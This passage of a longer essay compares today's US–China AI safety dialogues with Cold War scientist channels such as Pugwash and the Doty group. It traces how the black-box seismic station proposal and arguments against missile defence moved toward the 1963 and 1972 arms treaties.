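# AI Safety Expert Networks Compared with Cold War Scientist Channels

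## What it means for experts to have trust and access

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met privately to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, which gave its name to the conferences that followed. Smaller groups met alongside the conferences. Some of what the scientists discussed later appeared in arms control treaties, though how much the meetings contributed is still disputed.

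Experts now hold similar meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, which aims to keep frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, from causing catastrophic accidents, helping terrorists or escaping human control. The United States and China are among the leaders in building these models, and their governments do not trust each other. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior computer scientists from China and the West agree on joint statements about the risks. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced the first of these dialogues. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, as Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary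 of defense, said at a Brookings event (2025). The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence. Its interim edition drew on scientists from 30 countries, including China, according to Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024). Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks, and have linked these institutes in a network.

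### Talks that governments can disown

Diplomats classify talks between rival countries by who takes part. Track I talks are official and take place between governments, such as the dialogue on AI that American and Chinese officials were due to hold in September 2026. That planned dialogue prompted the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Track II talks are unofficial and bring together experts, scholars and former officials. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but include some serving officials, who speak for themselves rather than their ministries.

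Scholars now usually class the Pugwash conferences as Track II, as Christiansen (2019) notes in a doctoral thesis on informal diplomacy. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, recalls in Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy* that he and the psychiatrist William Davidson first put "Track Two" into print in 1981–82, a quarter of a century after the first Pugwash conference. Meetings do not always fit the label neatly, because a professor may arrive with something close to instructions from his government. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect Chinese participants in AI meetings to have closer government connections, on average, than American participants, and they point out that Soviet participants at Pugwash did too.

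Governments mostly gain deniability from such talks. If a minister suggests a limit on a weapon, the other side can treat it as a concession and give nothing in return, allies can become alarmed, and opponents at home can call it weakness. A retired ambassador can suggest the same limit over dinner without making an official offer. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of the dialogue, and can pick up an idea or walk away. He added that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies, so somebody else has to do that work. His colleague Ryan Hass gave an example of what happens without such preparation, calling the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks with China "shambolic" because the two sides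 arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) adds that officials in Track 1.5 meetings can test an idea on the other side before it enters formal policy, and that these meetings keep communication open when official talks collapse. Unofficial talks sometimes become official. The talks that produced the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization started as Track II and ended as Track I.

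Foreign ministries have often disliked unofficial dialogues. In his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, George Shultz admits that as American secretary of state he was wary of Track II and more than once had his officials tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with an initiative. He feared that Track II would confuse others about where the United States stood. After leaving office he joined such meetings and came to value them for exploring ways forward "without committing anyone to anything". Some governments have gone further and accused these dialogues of intruding on official policy-making, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). Deniability also has a drawback for the experts, because a government that can disown a channel can easily ignore it.

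### Five questions to ask of a channel

Whether a group of experts can do more than talk depends on access, credibility, trust, joint technical work and a ready proposal. A group can easily have some of these without the others, though people who praise expert meetings tend to treat all five as one thing.

Access is a participant's ability to put an idea before someone who can decide on it, directly or through a known intermediary. Shultz thought it essential that participants be people "to whom others will listen when they come home". Practitioners at USIP use "transfer" for the step in which an idea leaves the private room, for example in a confidential briefing or a memo. Former officials are so common in Track II because they know whom to call. Edelman says that no Track II can claim more access than a Track I. Access also has to be assessed separately for each country, because a scientist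 whom Kremlin leaders listen to may be sitting opposite one who cannot get a meeting in Washington.

A channel is credible to one side when that side's officials treat its findings as competent and not as the other side's instrument. It can lose credibility because of who funds it. Guest and colleagues report that Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom critics thought biased towards communism. Credibility can also conflict with access. An expert who is closer to his own government can deliver messages to it more easily, but the other side has more reason to suspect that he is speaking on his government's behalf.

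Trust here means the expectation, built by repeated dealings, that counterparts will speak frankly and keep their word. It can exist between people whose governments do not trust each other. Edelman describes the Brookings–Tsinghua talks as taking place in a setting "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", referring to the two governments. Between individuals, trust takes years and grows unevenly; Hass says that some rounds of the dialogue seemed to achieve nothing while others made sudden progress. Guest and colleagues warn that trust can be lost if participants overestimate one another's influence, because they will feel deceived when a colleague's university or company does the opposite of what the colleague said in the meeting. They advise organisers to make the limits of everyone's influence clear from the start.

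Joint technical work means that experts from both sides measure, test or analyse something together, instead of only exchanging views. Guest and colleagues think it a good way to begin, since technical problems more often have right answers that people can look for together, and the habit may carry over into harder political subjects. But joint work can also expose secrets. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology took more trust and hands-on cooperation, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. AI researchers face a similar problem, since a conversation about making a model safe can teach a rival how to make it more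 powerful.

A ready proposal is a text specific enough for officials to take up, with a scope, thresholds and a way to check compliance. "No AI system should help anyone build a biological weapon" is a red line, a statement of what must never happen. To make it a ready proposal, somebody has to specify which models it covers, what test result counts as crossing the line, who runs the test and how the other country will know the test took place.

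Suppose that ten virologists, five from each of two hostile countries, have met every spring for twelve years. When a laboratory in one country has a leak, the members from that country call the others the same night and tell them the truth. The group has a great deal of trust but no access, because none of its members has ever met a minister or anybody who works for one. When the leak becomes a crisis, both cabinets decide what to do without knowing that the group exists. If one member on each side had a former student in the cabinet office, the same group with the same findings might have mattered a good deal.

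### Experts who share a diagnosis

Political scientists have a theory of how a small group like this could change what states do. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members have four things in common:

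- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid;
- a practical policy project, which they pursue in the belief that it will make people better off.

Haas starts from the fact that leaders often do not know their own interests. A leader who does not understand how a missile defence system changes an enemy's calculations cannot say whether his country is better off with one, so he asks specialists. They may tell him outright where his interest lies, or explain the problem in a way that lets him work it out himself. If specialists in several capitals hold the same causal beliefs, their governments may arrive at compatible policies, and governments that have changed course can then press others to follow.

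Leaders do not always notice what they don't understand. Haas observes that it often takes a shock, such as a crisis or an accident, to break their habits and send them looking for expert help. He leaves open why they then listen. One school of thought holds that under uncertainty leaders defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. Another holds that they defer only to advice that serves goals they already had, in which case an expert group with an excellent proposal still has to wait for a leader who wants it for their own reasons.

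Haas acknowledges that the distribution of power between states limits how far any expert network's preferences become policy, and that politics tends to settle an issue when experts disagree. He also notes that earlier studies of science policy found that scientists had only a slight and short-lived influence on American policy and regulation.

In the same journal issue, Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applied the idea to nuclear arms control. The experts he describes were Americans from several factions that agreed on enough to unite against their domestic rivals. They worked out the theory of arms control, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. On Adler's account, the shared understanding came from a national community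 rather than an international meeting, and contact between the two countries helped it spread. Timing also seems to have mattered, since Adler cites observers who saw no interest in these ideas among Soviet military planners in the early 1960s and some change after the Cuban missile crisis.

For AI, this shifts attention from the joint statements to what happens beforehand in each capital. Organisers choose Chinese and American participants partly because they already care about safety, a practice Guest and colleagues recommend. These scientists look like an epistemic community because they agree about the dangers of AI, but their agreement is weak evidence that experts in either country generally agree, let alone the experts whom officials consult.

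### The claim that AI dialogues are a new Pugwash

People who introduce the AI dialogues to the public often present them as heirs to Pugwash. In July 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called for a new Pugwash movement devoted to AI in *AI's Pugwash Moment*, recalling the 22 scientists from ten countries who met in 1957. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, recounts the manifesto that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued in 1955 and the conferences that came out of it, then introduces IDAIS as a "similarly urgent exchange across divides". He credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. IDAIS participants also compared the task with Cold War efforts to avert nuclear war at their Beijing meeting in 2024, according to Silicon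 UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. Pugwash itself is still active, and its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that it helped to organise a conference on AI and nuclear war in July 2026, on the Vatican's estate at Castel Gandolfo.

The comparison suggests that scientists who talk across a political divide can eventually shape treaties. There are two kinds of doubt about this.

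AI may be too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to hold, and Hatz collects the usual objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect and count than missiles, which makes it much harder for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement. AI also changes faster than institutions do, private firms develop most of it, and governments lack the shared view of the danger that Hiroshima gave them in 1945. Slaughter and Chehadé had already conceded part of this, writing that AI held as much promise as peril and that its destructive capacity was still more theoretical than real.

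Hatz answers that the comparison is useful even where the cases differ, because it can show why a nuclear remedy would fail for AI. Mauricio Baker, whose work she reviews, also argues that verification might be manageable if it focused on hardware, especially the chips that AI needs. The objections affect expert channels in different ways. Because AI is software, it is harder to have a proposal ready, but this doesn't affect whether a scientist can reach a president. Private ownership does affect access, because a president who accepts the scientist's idea still needs the companies to cooperate. The lack of consensus about risk is the most serious problem for Haas's theory, because an epistemic community consists of people who share causal beliefs.

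The other doubt is whether Pugwash did as much as its admirers say. Guest and colleagues chose it as the most relevant precedent for AI safety dialogues, but they report that Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. They also cite historians of Pugwash who consider the organisers' belief that scientists could put national loyalties aside partly a myth, though one they think helped to keep goodwill alive in bad years. Adler's history also supports the doubt. If Americans had worked out the main ideas at home, the conferences may have passed them on without originating them. Adler also lists several reasons Soviet leaders had of their own to sign the 1972 treaty, including fear of the American lead in technology and the wish to spend less on arms.

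This raises the standard of evidence for the meetings' influence, though it doesn't prove that they made no difference. It is not enough that scientists discussed a test ban and governments later signed one. Establishing influence requires showing who passed the idea from the meetings to a government, which official received it, and what that official did because of it.

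## Pugwash and the nuclear test ban, 1957–1963

The test ban is a good case to try this on because documents survive from most stages of one idea's path from a Pugwash conference to the leaders of both countries.

### From the manifesto to the first meeting

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that Albert Einstein had signed with other scientists. It warned that the hydrogen bomb had put humanity in "universal peril" and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to help avert nuclear war. Leopold Infeld of Poland was the only one of the eleven scientists who signed to come from the Eastern bloc, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020).

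Russell had hoped for Soviet support. He sent a draft to one Soviet scientist, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, whose cautiously positive reply went through the Communist Party leadership first. Skobeltsyn asked to meet and edit the text together, but the meeting never took place, and no Soviet scientist signed. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Fabian Lüscher, 2020) uses Soviet archives to trace the contacts that followed. In October 1956 Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, visited Russell in the Welsh village of Chirk. Russell promised him a conference of scientists, not politicians, that would pass only unanimous resolutions and avoid disputed political questions. He then asked what Topchiev thought of the revolution that had just broken out in Hungary. Topchiev replied that he could hardly judge, since he had no Soviet newspapers and the English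 ones contradicted each other.

The organisers planned to meet in India, but the Suez crisis disrupted this plan, and they accepted Cyrus Eaton's offer of his estate at Pugwash. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* lists 22 scientists at the July 1957 meeting: seven Americans, three Soviets, three Japanese, two Britons, two Canadians and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. The Americans included Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Leo Szilard, a veteran of the wartime bomb project. In *Leo Szilard*, an account he drafted a month after the meeting, Szilard (1987) dwelt on the informal talks, in which a man could listen and answer "with a frown or a smile".

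### How Moscow chose its scientists

The Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a delegation of four. Topchiev, Skobeltsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin came from the Academy. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide but also watched the meeting for the KGB.

Topchiev had belonged to the party since 1932 and had been a deputy minister. He reported on his foreign trips at length to the Central Committee and sometimes directly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Anne Eaton, Cyrus's wife, noted that Skobeltsyn was not a party member and that he had served on the scientific advisory group for the United Nations talks on atomic energy in the 1940s.

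Back in Moscow, Topchiev told the Academy's leadership that there had been fierce political disagreements, which he did not describe, but that scientists from opposed systems could still find a "common language". Lüscher thinks he needed to mention the disagreements to assure his superiors that he had conceded nothing, and the common language to give them a reason to send him again.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, argued that Moscow should use the scientists' movement to strengthen its demand for disarmament. On 2 August 1957 the Central Committee ordered a press campaign about Pugwash and a large conference in Moscow, which the Soviet participants were to promote among their Western contacts. Within two weeks 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement supporting their government's latest proposal, an uninspected pause in nuclear tests. The Soviet delegation to the second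 Pugwash conference, in Canada in 1958, travelled with party directives, as Soviet scientists going abroad usually did.

The Soviet participants had excellent access to their rulers, but this somewhat weakened their credibility in the West. Matthew Evangelista, an American political scientist, calls this the "paradox of state strength". A scientist in a centralised dictatorship could reach its rulers more easily than an American could reach the White House, but the American was freer to criticise his government. Kraft and Sachse note that the Western organisers understood this and valued the Soviet scientists' access because it gave them a view into the Kremlin and possibly a way of reaching it.

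### How the Americans got close to Kennedy

A small Continuing Committee ran Pugwash between conferences. It chose the guests, often on personal recommendation, forbade participants to attribute remarks afterwards, and set aside small rooms at the conference hotels for private talks. By March 1959, its Soviet members were Topchiev, Skobeltsyn and Evgeny Fedorov, according to its letterhead (Pugwash Continuing Committee, 1959). Fedorov had also worked in the official channel, leading the Soviet experts at the 1958 Geneva talks on test detection.

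Rabinowitch and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who served as secretary general in London, had no comparable position. They were outsiders in their own capitals and needed colleagues who were "well in with government", in the words of the Committee's notes. Carola Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible* (2020), uses those notes to show how hard such colleagues were to recruit. The Committee had planned a conference in Moscow for April 1960, but too few suitable Americans accepted. Sachse thinks an April meeting might have cleared up some technical disagreements about verifying a test ban before the Paris summit, which collapsed that spring. The Committee moved the conference to September, but the American presidential campaign then deterred more guests.

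Eaton was a large part of the difficulty. He was a friend of Khrushchev and had won the Lenin Peace Prize, and the American press connected his name with every conference. In September 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expected to advise John F. Kennedy if Kennedy won, went to London and told Topchiev that American scientists did not dare go to Moscow during the campaign because "they might be attacked at home". He added that Americans had worked for two years to win their government's support for Pugwash and now seemed close to getting it. Topchiev tried to help by assuring everyone that Soviet leaders held Pugwash in the highest regard, but this made the Americans more nervous.

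Topchiev conceded the main points. The conferences would continue as "private meetings", the Committee would separate guests like Eaton from participants, and nobody would issue publicity without its consent. Within days the Americans publicly distanced themselves from Eaton.

The conference finally met in Moscow at the end of November 1960, after Kennedy's victory. Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow attended, and both then joined Kennedy's staff. Wiesner and Fedorov came to know each other better there and at later conferences. Others who had advised the US government later took part, including the chemist George Kistiakowsky and the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi. The British government at first dismissed the conferences as "communist front gatherings", but it backed the two held in England in 1962 and tried to influence who attended and what they said.

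The new contacts did not restrain either government. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, after a pause of almost three years, while Pugwash was meeting in Stowe, Vermont. Rotblat remembered the news casting "a deep shadow over the gathering".

### The black boxes

Underground tests were the hardest to police. In the summer of 1958, American, Soviet and British experts met in Geneva to work out how a monitoring system could detect nuclear explosions. According to Physics Today, they had to extrapolate from seismic measurements of only one underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American blast called Rainier. They nevertheless agreed that a monitoring system was technically feasible. It would still leave doubtful cases, because seismographs also record earthquakes, which cannot always be distinguished from explosions. The Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the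 site of a doubtful tremor, but the Soviet government had resisted inspections on its territory since the 1940s.

Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962. The private *Notes on COSWA IX and X* (1963) record a meeting of perhaps 50 people on disarmament and security in Cambridge in late August, and another in London from 2 to 7 September. Three Americans and three Soviets who attended proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", as a way around the inspection problem.

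The Federation of American Scientists described the plan in its newsletter. Technicians would install unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment in the regions where most earthquakes occur, and an international body or the other side would be involved in the equipment and data collection. Records made close to a tremor give better evidence of its cause than records made thousands of miles away, so the stations could show that many suspicious events were earthquakes, leaving fewer for inspectors to visit. No foreigners would need to live at the stations.

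The idea reached both leaders within weeks. *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, a tape in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, records Kennedy and his advisers discussing a Soviet message about a test moratorium. Kennedy saw little advantage in what he called "an unpoliced moratorium for three years". Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, asked whether including "those automatic stations" would make a difference. Kennedy's written reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, shows that Khrushchev had already suggested two or three of them. Kennedy wrote that the stations might well make agreement easier, but that his scientists wanted many more than two or three, together with "a modest number of on-site inspections". Wiesner may also have told Kennedy about the stations, but in these two documents the suggestion comes from Khrushchev.

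Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, set out the technical objections in the House of Commons on 22 November (Hansard, 1962). Monitoring the Soviet Union would take a very large number of instruments, and many people would have to service and replace them, which might complicate detection. The host country might also tamper with the instruments, which specialists called "spoofing". Christopher Mayhew, a Labour member, argued that the stations answered Soviet objections without weakening Western safeguards. When another member asked whether Britain would still want inspections if the instruments proved satisfactory, Macmillan said that was "the present view, certainly".

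### Three inspections or seven

On 19 December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote that its settlement made it possible to "solve a far simpler question", the ending of nuclear tests. His full offer was three automatic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. According to Hansard, international personnel would have access to the stations. Khrushchev considered the inspections a large concession. On 28 December his ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, and the American diplomat Averell Harriman discussed Khrushchev's new acceptance of inspections in principle, according to the State Department's *December 1962*, a list of documents.

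Kennedy replied the same day that he was encouraged but needed eight or ten inspections, according to a news summary reproduced by Realtime1960s. He also asked for different sites for the stations. An editor's note to Kennedy's letter says that Khrushchev agreed on 7 January to move two of them. He did not increase the number of inspections. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that at talks later that month the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations and agreed to send their data to an international centre, while the Americans read out suggestions for automatic stations in the United States.

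The two sides also seem to have misunderstood each other about the number of inspections. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American negotiator recalls a short conversation with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in late October 1962. Kuznetsov asked whether Washington could accept two or three stations and two or three inspections, which was close to what Khrushchev offered in December. The negotiator was still explaining this conversation four months later, which suggests that Moscow had read more into it than he intended.

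The Western figure fell from about twenty inspections a year to seven. Kennedy and Macmillan's joint message for Khrushchev called the gap between the Soviet figure of three and the Western seven "not impossible to resolve" in substance, and the difference over automatic stations "fairly narrow" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). In April 1963 their ambassadors brought Khrushchev a new proposal to spread a lump sum of inspections over seven years. The total was believed to be 30, or just over four a year, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past). By then Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw even his original offer.

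The treaty failed over a difference of only four inspections a year. The joint message traced the two numbers to "two different lines of reasoning". The argument over the black boxes suggests that the Western governments started from the number of tremors that instruments would leave unexplained and asked how many they had to visit to deter cheating. The federation's newsletter reported hints that Washington might accept fewer inspections if the rest of the system were "foolproof". The Soviet government seems to have treated inspections as a political concession and seen the seismology as little reason to offer more. It welcomed the boxes as a way out of the inspection dispute, while Washington regarded them as a supplement to inspections and to its own detection system.

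The six scientists had found a device that both governments liked, but the governments still had to settle how many stations there would be, where they would go, who would service them, how to prevent tampering and how many inspections each station was worth. The last question proved decisive, and a joint study might have answered it or at least narrowed the range. Better science might still not have been enough. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, notes that both leaders faced factions at home that opposed any compromise.

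### A ban without inspectors

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow in August 1963, bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could watch for explosions there without sending anyone into the other's territory, so the treaty needed neither inspectors nor black boxes.

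The Cuban crisis probably did most to persuade the leaders to seek a treaty. Khrushchev used it as his reason for reopening the subject, and he and Kennedy spent the following months bargaining personally over details that their delegations had argued about since 1958. The crisis did not settle the dispute over inspections, and a partial ban was the treaty they could have without settling it. This had a considerable drawback, since both superpowers went on testing underground, and Brac regrets the lost chance to hold back the development of tactical warheads.

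### How much Pugwash mattered

American critics at the time thought that Pugwash served Moscow. Library catalogues list the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's staff analysis, *Pugwash Conferences* (1961), under propaganda, and the subcommittee again examined Soviet attempts to influence the conferences in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964). *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reports that some later writers have described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.

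The Soviet archives partly support the claim that Pugwash was a Soviet front. The party approved the delegates, sent a KGB man with them and used the conferences in its propaganda. But the archives do not show that the Western participants did what Moscow wanted. In 1960 Wiesner set the conditions and Topchiev accepted them. In 1962 the American government took from Pugwash only what suited it and held out for more inspections. Both episodes count against the claim, since a front should have served Moscow better.

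Paul Rubinson, an American historian, makes a more serious criticism. According to Sachse's summary, he argues that scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped to preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and to make a comprehensive test ban impossible. On this view, Pugwash's influence was real but harmful. The black boxes lend the argument some support. While the dispute was about how many tremors remained in doubt, every technical improvement gave the negotiators another number to argue over, and nobody had to decide whether a few undetected small tests would matter. But the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors predated Pugwash, and it seems unlikely that Washington would have signed a comprehensive ban without inspections, even if the scientists had not been involved.

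Sachse is more favourable. She argues that contacts such as the one between Wiesner and Fedorov helped to keep the effort for a test ban going through the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and so contributed to the treaty. This is plausible but hard to document, because the Pugwash leaders preferred to do business by word of mouth and many government files remain classified. Kraft and Sachse conclude that historians should worry less about influence in the narrow sense, and suggest that the organisation's long life is a sign of its usefulness. That seems too generous, since organisations can last for decades after they stop being useful.

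For the black boxes, at least, most questions about Pugwash's influence can be answered. Six scientists proposed them in England, and by the end of the month Khrushchev had put the idea to Kennedy. The Nobel Prize page says that insights from Pugwash "tend to penetrate quickly" to policy-makers, and this one did. Who carried it to Khrushchev is less certain. Topchiev, who sometimes reported to him directly, is an obvious candidate, but he died of a heart attack that December. It is well documented that officials bargained over the idea for months and then signed a treaty that did not use it.

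The American magazine editor Norman Cousins provided another unofficial channel, carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. Any credit given to private diplomacy for the treaty must therefore be shared between him and Pugwash.

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is still the fullest case for the scientists' influence. He worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, and showed how foreign ideas could move through a closed political system once a well-placed scientist took them up. He has since written on ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, that newer research, including Lüscher's, gives a much richer account than his own. According to Kraft and colleagues, the book emphasizes Pugwash's part in two later agreements, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range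 missiles.

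## American and Soviet scientists on missile defence, 1964–1972

The black-box proposal reached Khrushchev within weeks, but the test ban did not include the boxes. On missile defence, American scientists argued that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, would make both countries less safe. They took years to make progress with their Soviet colleagues, but the two governments eventually signed a treaty that matched this argument fairly closely.

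### How a shield adds missiles

Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, have 200 single-warhead missiles each. Each expects a surprise attack to destroy half its missiles and believes it can deter such an attack if the other half would still reach their targets, so both have exactly as many missiles as they need.

Suppose A now builds 50 interceptors. B's planners have to assume that every interceptor will stop a warhead, so they want 150 missiles to survive an attack instead of 100. That means owning 300 missiles instead of 200. If the interceptors then work only half the time, B's reply to a surprise attack would land 125 warheads on A, compared with 100 before A built its defence.

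B could also put three warheads on each missile it already has. The 100 surviving missiles would carry 300 warheads, far more than A can stop. But all 200 missiles together would carry 600, enough to aim three at every missile A owns. B only wanted to be sure it could retaliate, but A now faces a force that could disarm it, and has a reason to build more weapons of its own.

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann also warned that a defence that could never stop a full attack might cope with the few missiles left after a first strike, so a country with such a defence would be more tempted to strike first in a crisis. He thought that such systems could not seriously protect a population, because there were too many ways to defeat or go around them.

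Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, an American electrical engineer, took the argument to the Pugwash conference at Udaipur, India, in 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, heard Ruina argue that year for a ban on defensive systems. According to the American minutes of a meeting in December 1967 (the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*), Millionshchikov admitted that the Soviet side had opposed the idea without thinking it worth analysing. He explained that nobody could propose a ban on defences alone to a Soviet public that remembered the Second World War, "let alone to ourselves". The Soviet Union had also begun to build an ABM system around Moscow.

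Gell-Mann also had trouble being heard at home. He recalled that one of his reports had little influence because, to his surprise, its secrecy kept it from influential people in government.

### The Doty group

Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised the White House, ran a smaller channel called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study alongside Pugwash. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's files, dates the first efforts to organise it to 1961. The Ford Foundation began funding it in 1963, and Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation. The first joint meeting was held off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over two weeks in June 1964, and its agenda included missile defence. A second meeting followed in Moscow in 1965.

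Doty's meetings were smaller than the Pugwash conferences, which brought together dozens of scientists from many countries. They involved perhaps twenty people from two countries, who could spend a whole day on one subject. The participants issued no statement, and Millionshchikov asked the Americans to tell any journalist who enquired that they were in Moscow on "a purely scientific visit". Ruina still thought the group was too large, and wanted a handful of people who could work the problem out on a blackboard.

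The same people also kept taking part. Doty and Millionshchikov exchanged cables and letters for years. Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, had both written for the 1960 special issue on arms control of *Daedalus*, the Academy's journal. In 1967 Ruina met Soviet scientists who remembered what he and his colleagues had said in 1964 and could tell him where the American position had changed.

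The Vietnam War nearly ended the contact. In late 1966 Millionshchikov thought he could invite Americans to Moscow to discuss missiles, but he failed to get clearance, according to an unevaluated intelligence report in the National Security Archive (1967). He blamed the war. In June 1967 he said he felt the talks were urgent, and he sent the invitation in October.

Seven Americans went, including Wiesner, Ruina, Kissinger and George Rathjens, who evaluated weapons for the Institute for Defense Analyses. They had met officials from the State Department and the arms control agency on 5 December. Most of the group thought the best result would be to bring the Soviet government into official talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967).

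The ten Soviet participants included Lev Artsimovich, a physicist who led the country's research on nuclear fusion. Nine more people sat in the back row and took no part in the discussion. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies most of them, including a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general who handled disarmament for the General Staff, a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel. The American minutes describe one of the Soviet speakers, Aleksandr Shchukin, as an academician from an institute in Leningrad. He was also a lieutenant general and a deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, so the Americans may not have known how powerful he was.

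### Kosygin's refusal and the Moscow meeting

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey. US defence secretary Robert McNamara argued that missile defences could provoke an arms race and even a first strike on the country that built them. Kosygin rejected this reasoning, according to the encyclopedia article *ABM treaty*. Later that year the United States decided to build a "thin" ABM system of its own, mainly against China.

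When the Doty group met on 28 December, the Americans used their own government as an example. Rathjens told the Soviet scientists that the United States was developing missiles with several warheads in response to Soviet defences, and conceded that this might be an overreaction. Ruina said that such warheads were first meant to penetrate defences, but that the other side might take them for a first-strike weapon. He added that the Soviet programme had made it hard for American opponents of ABM to argue their case at home. Doty handed out copies of a speech by McNamara.

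The Soviet scientists did not change their position. Shchukin disputed that defences had led to multiple warheads, and repeated at length that improving a defence was moral at any level of armament. Anatoly Blagonravov, a rocket specialist, thought that engineers would go on improving missiles whatever the other side did, though he granted that defences could affect the number of missiles. When Wiesner suggested that small ABM systems might be tolerable if they clearly did not upset the balance, Shchukin answered that such a system would be "a cobweb", useless against any attack.

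They were pleased by something else. In 1964 the Americans had wanted to limit defences alone. Now they offered to discuss offensive and defensive missiles together, as Soviet proposals had long demanded. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, called this very different from what he had heard at Udaipur, and Millionshchikov welcomed "a certain shift" in his colleagues' views. Wiesner had brought a paper with four choices:

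- let the arms race run;
- ban defences and freeze offensive weapons;
- ban defences and cut offensive weapons;
- limit both, with some defences allowed.

Khvostov favoured the last.

Vietnam took up the whole second day, and Millionshchikov said that he could not imagine an arms agreement while the war went on. The group still agreed on about a dozen questions for further study, such as how to equate defensive with offensive missiles and what each side could check without inspectors. Millionshchikov would not yet take them to his government. He said that a Soviet leader would examine him on them like a student, and he did not want to be asked questions he could not answer.

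### From official talks to the treaty

The Soviet government put off Johnson's proposals for arms talks by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968 the two governments were about to announce formal talks when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 1 September Doty, Wiesner and two colleagues cabled Millionshchikov, who visited the United States the following April. The group met again in Moscow on 30 October 1969, shortly before the official Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began.

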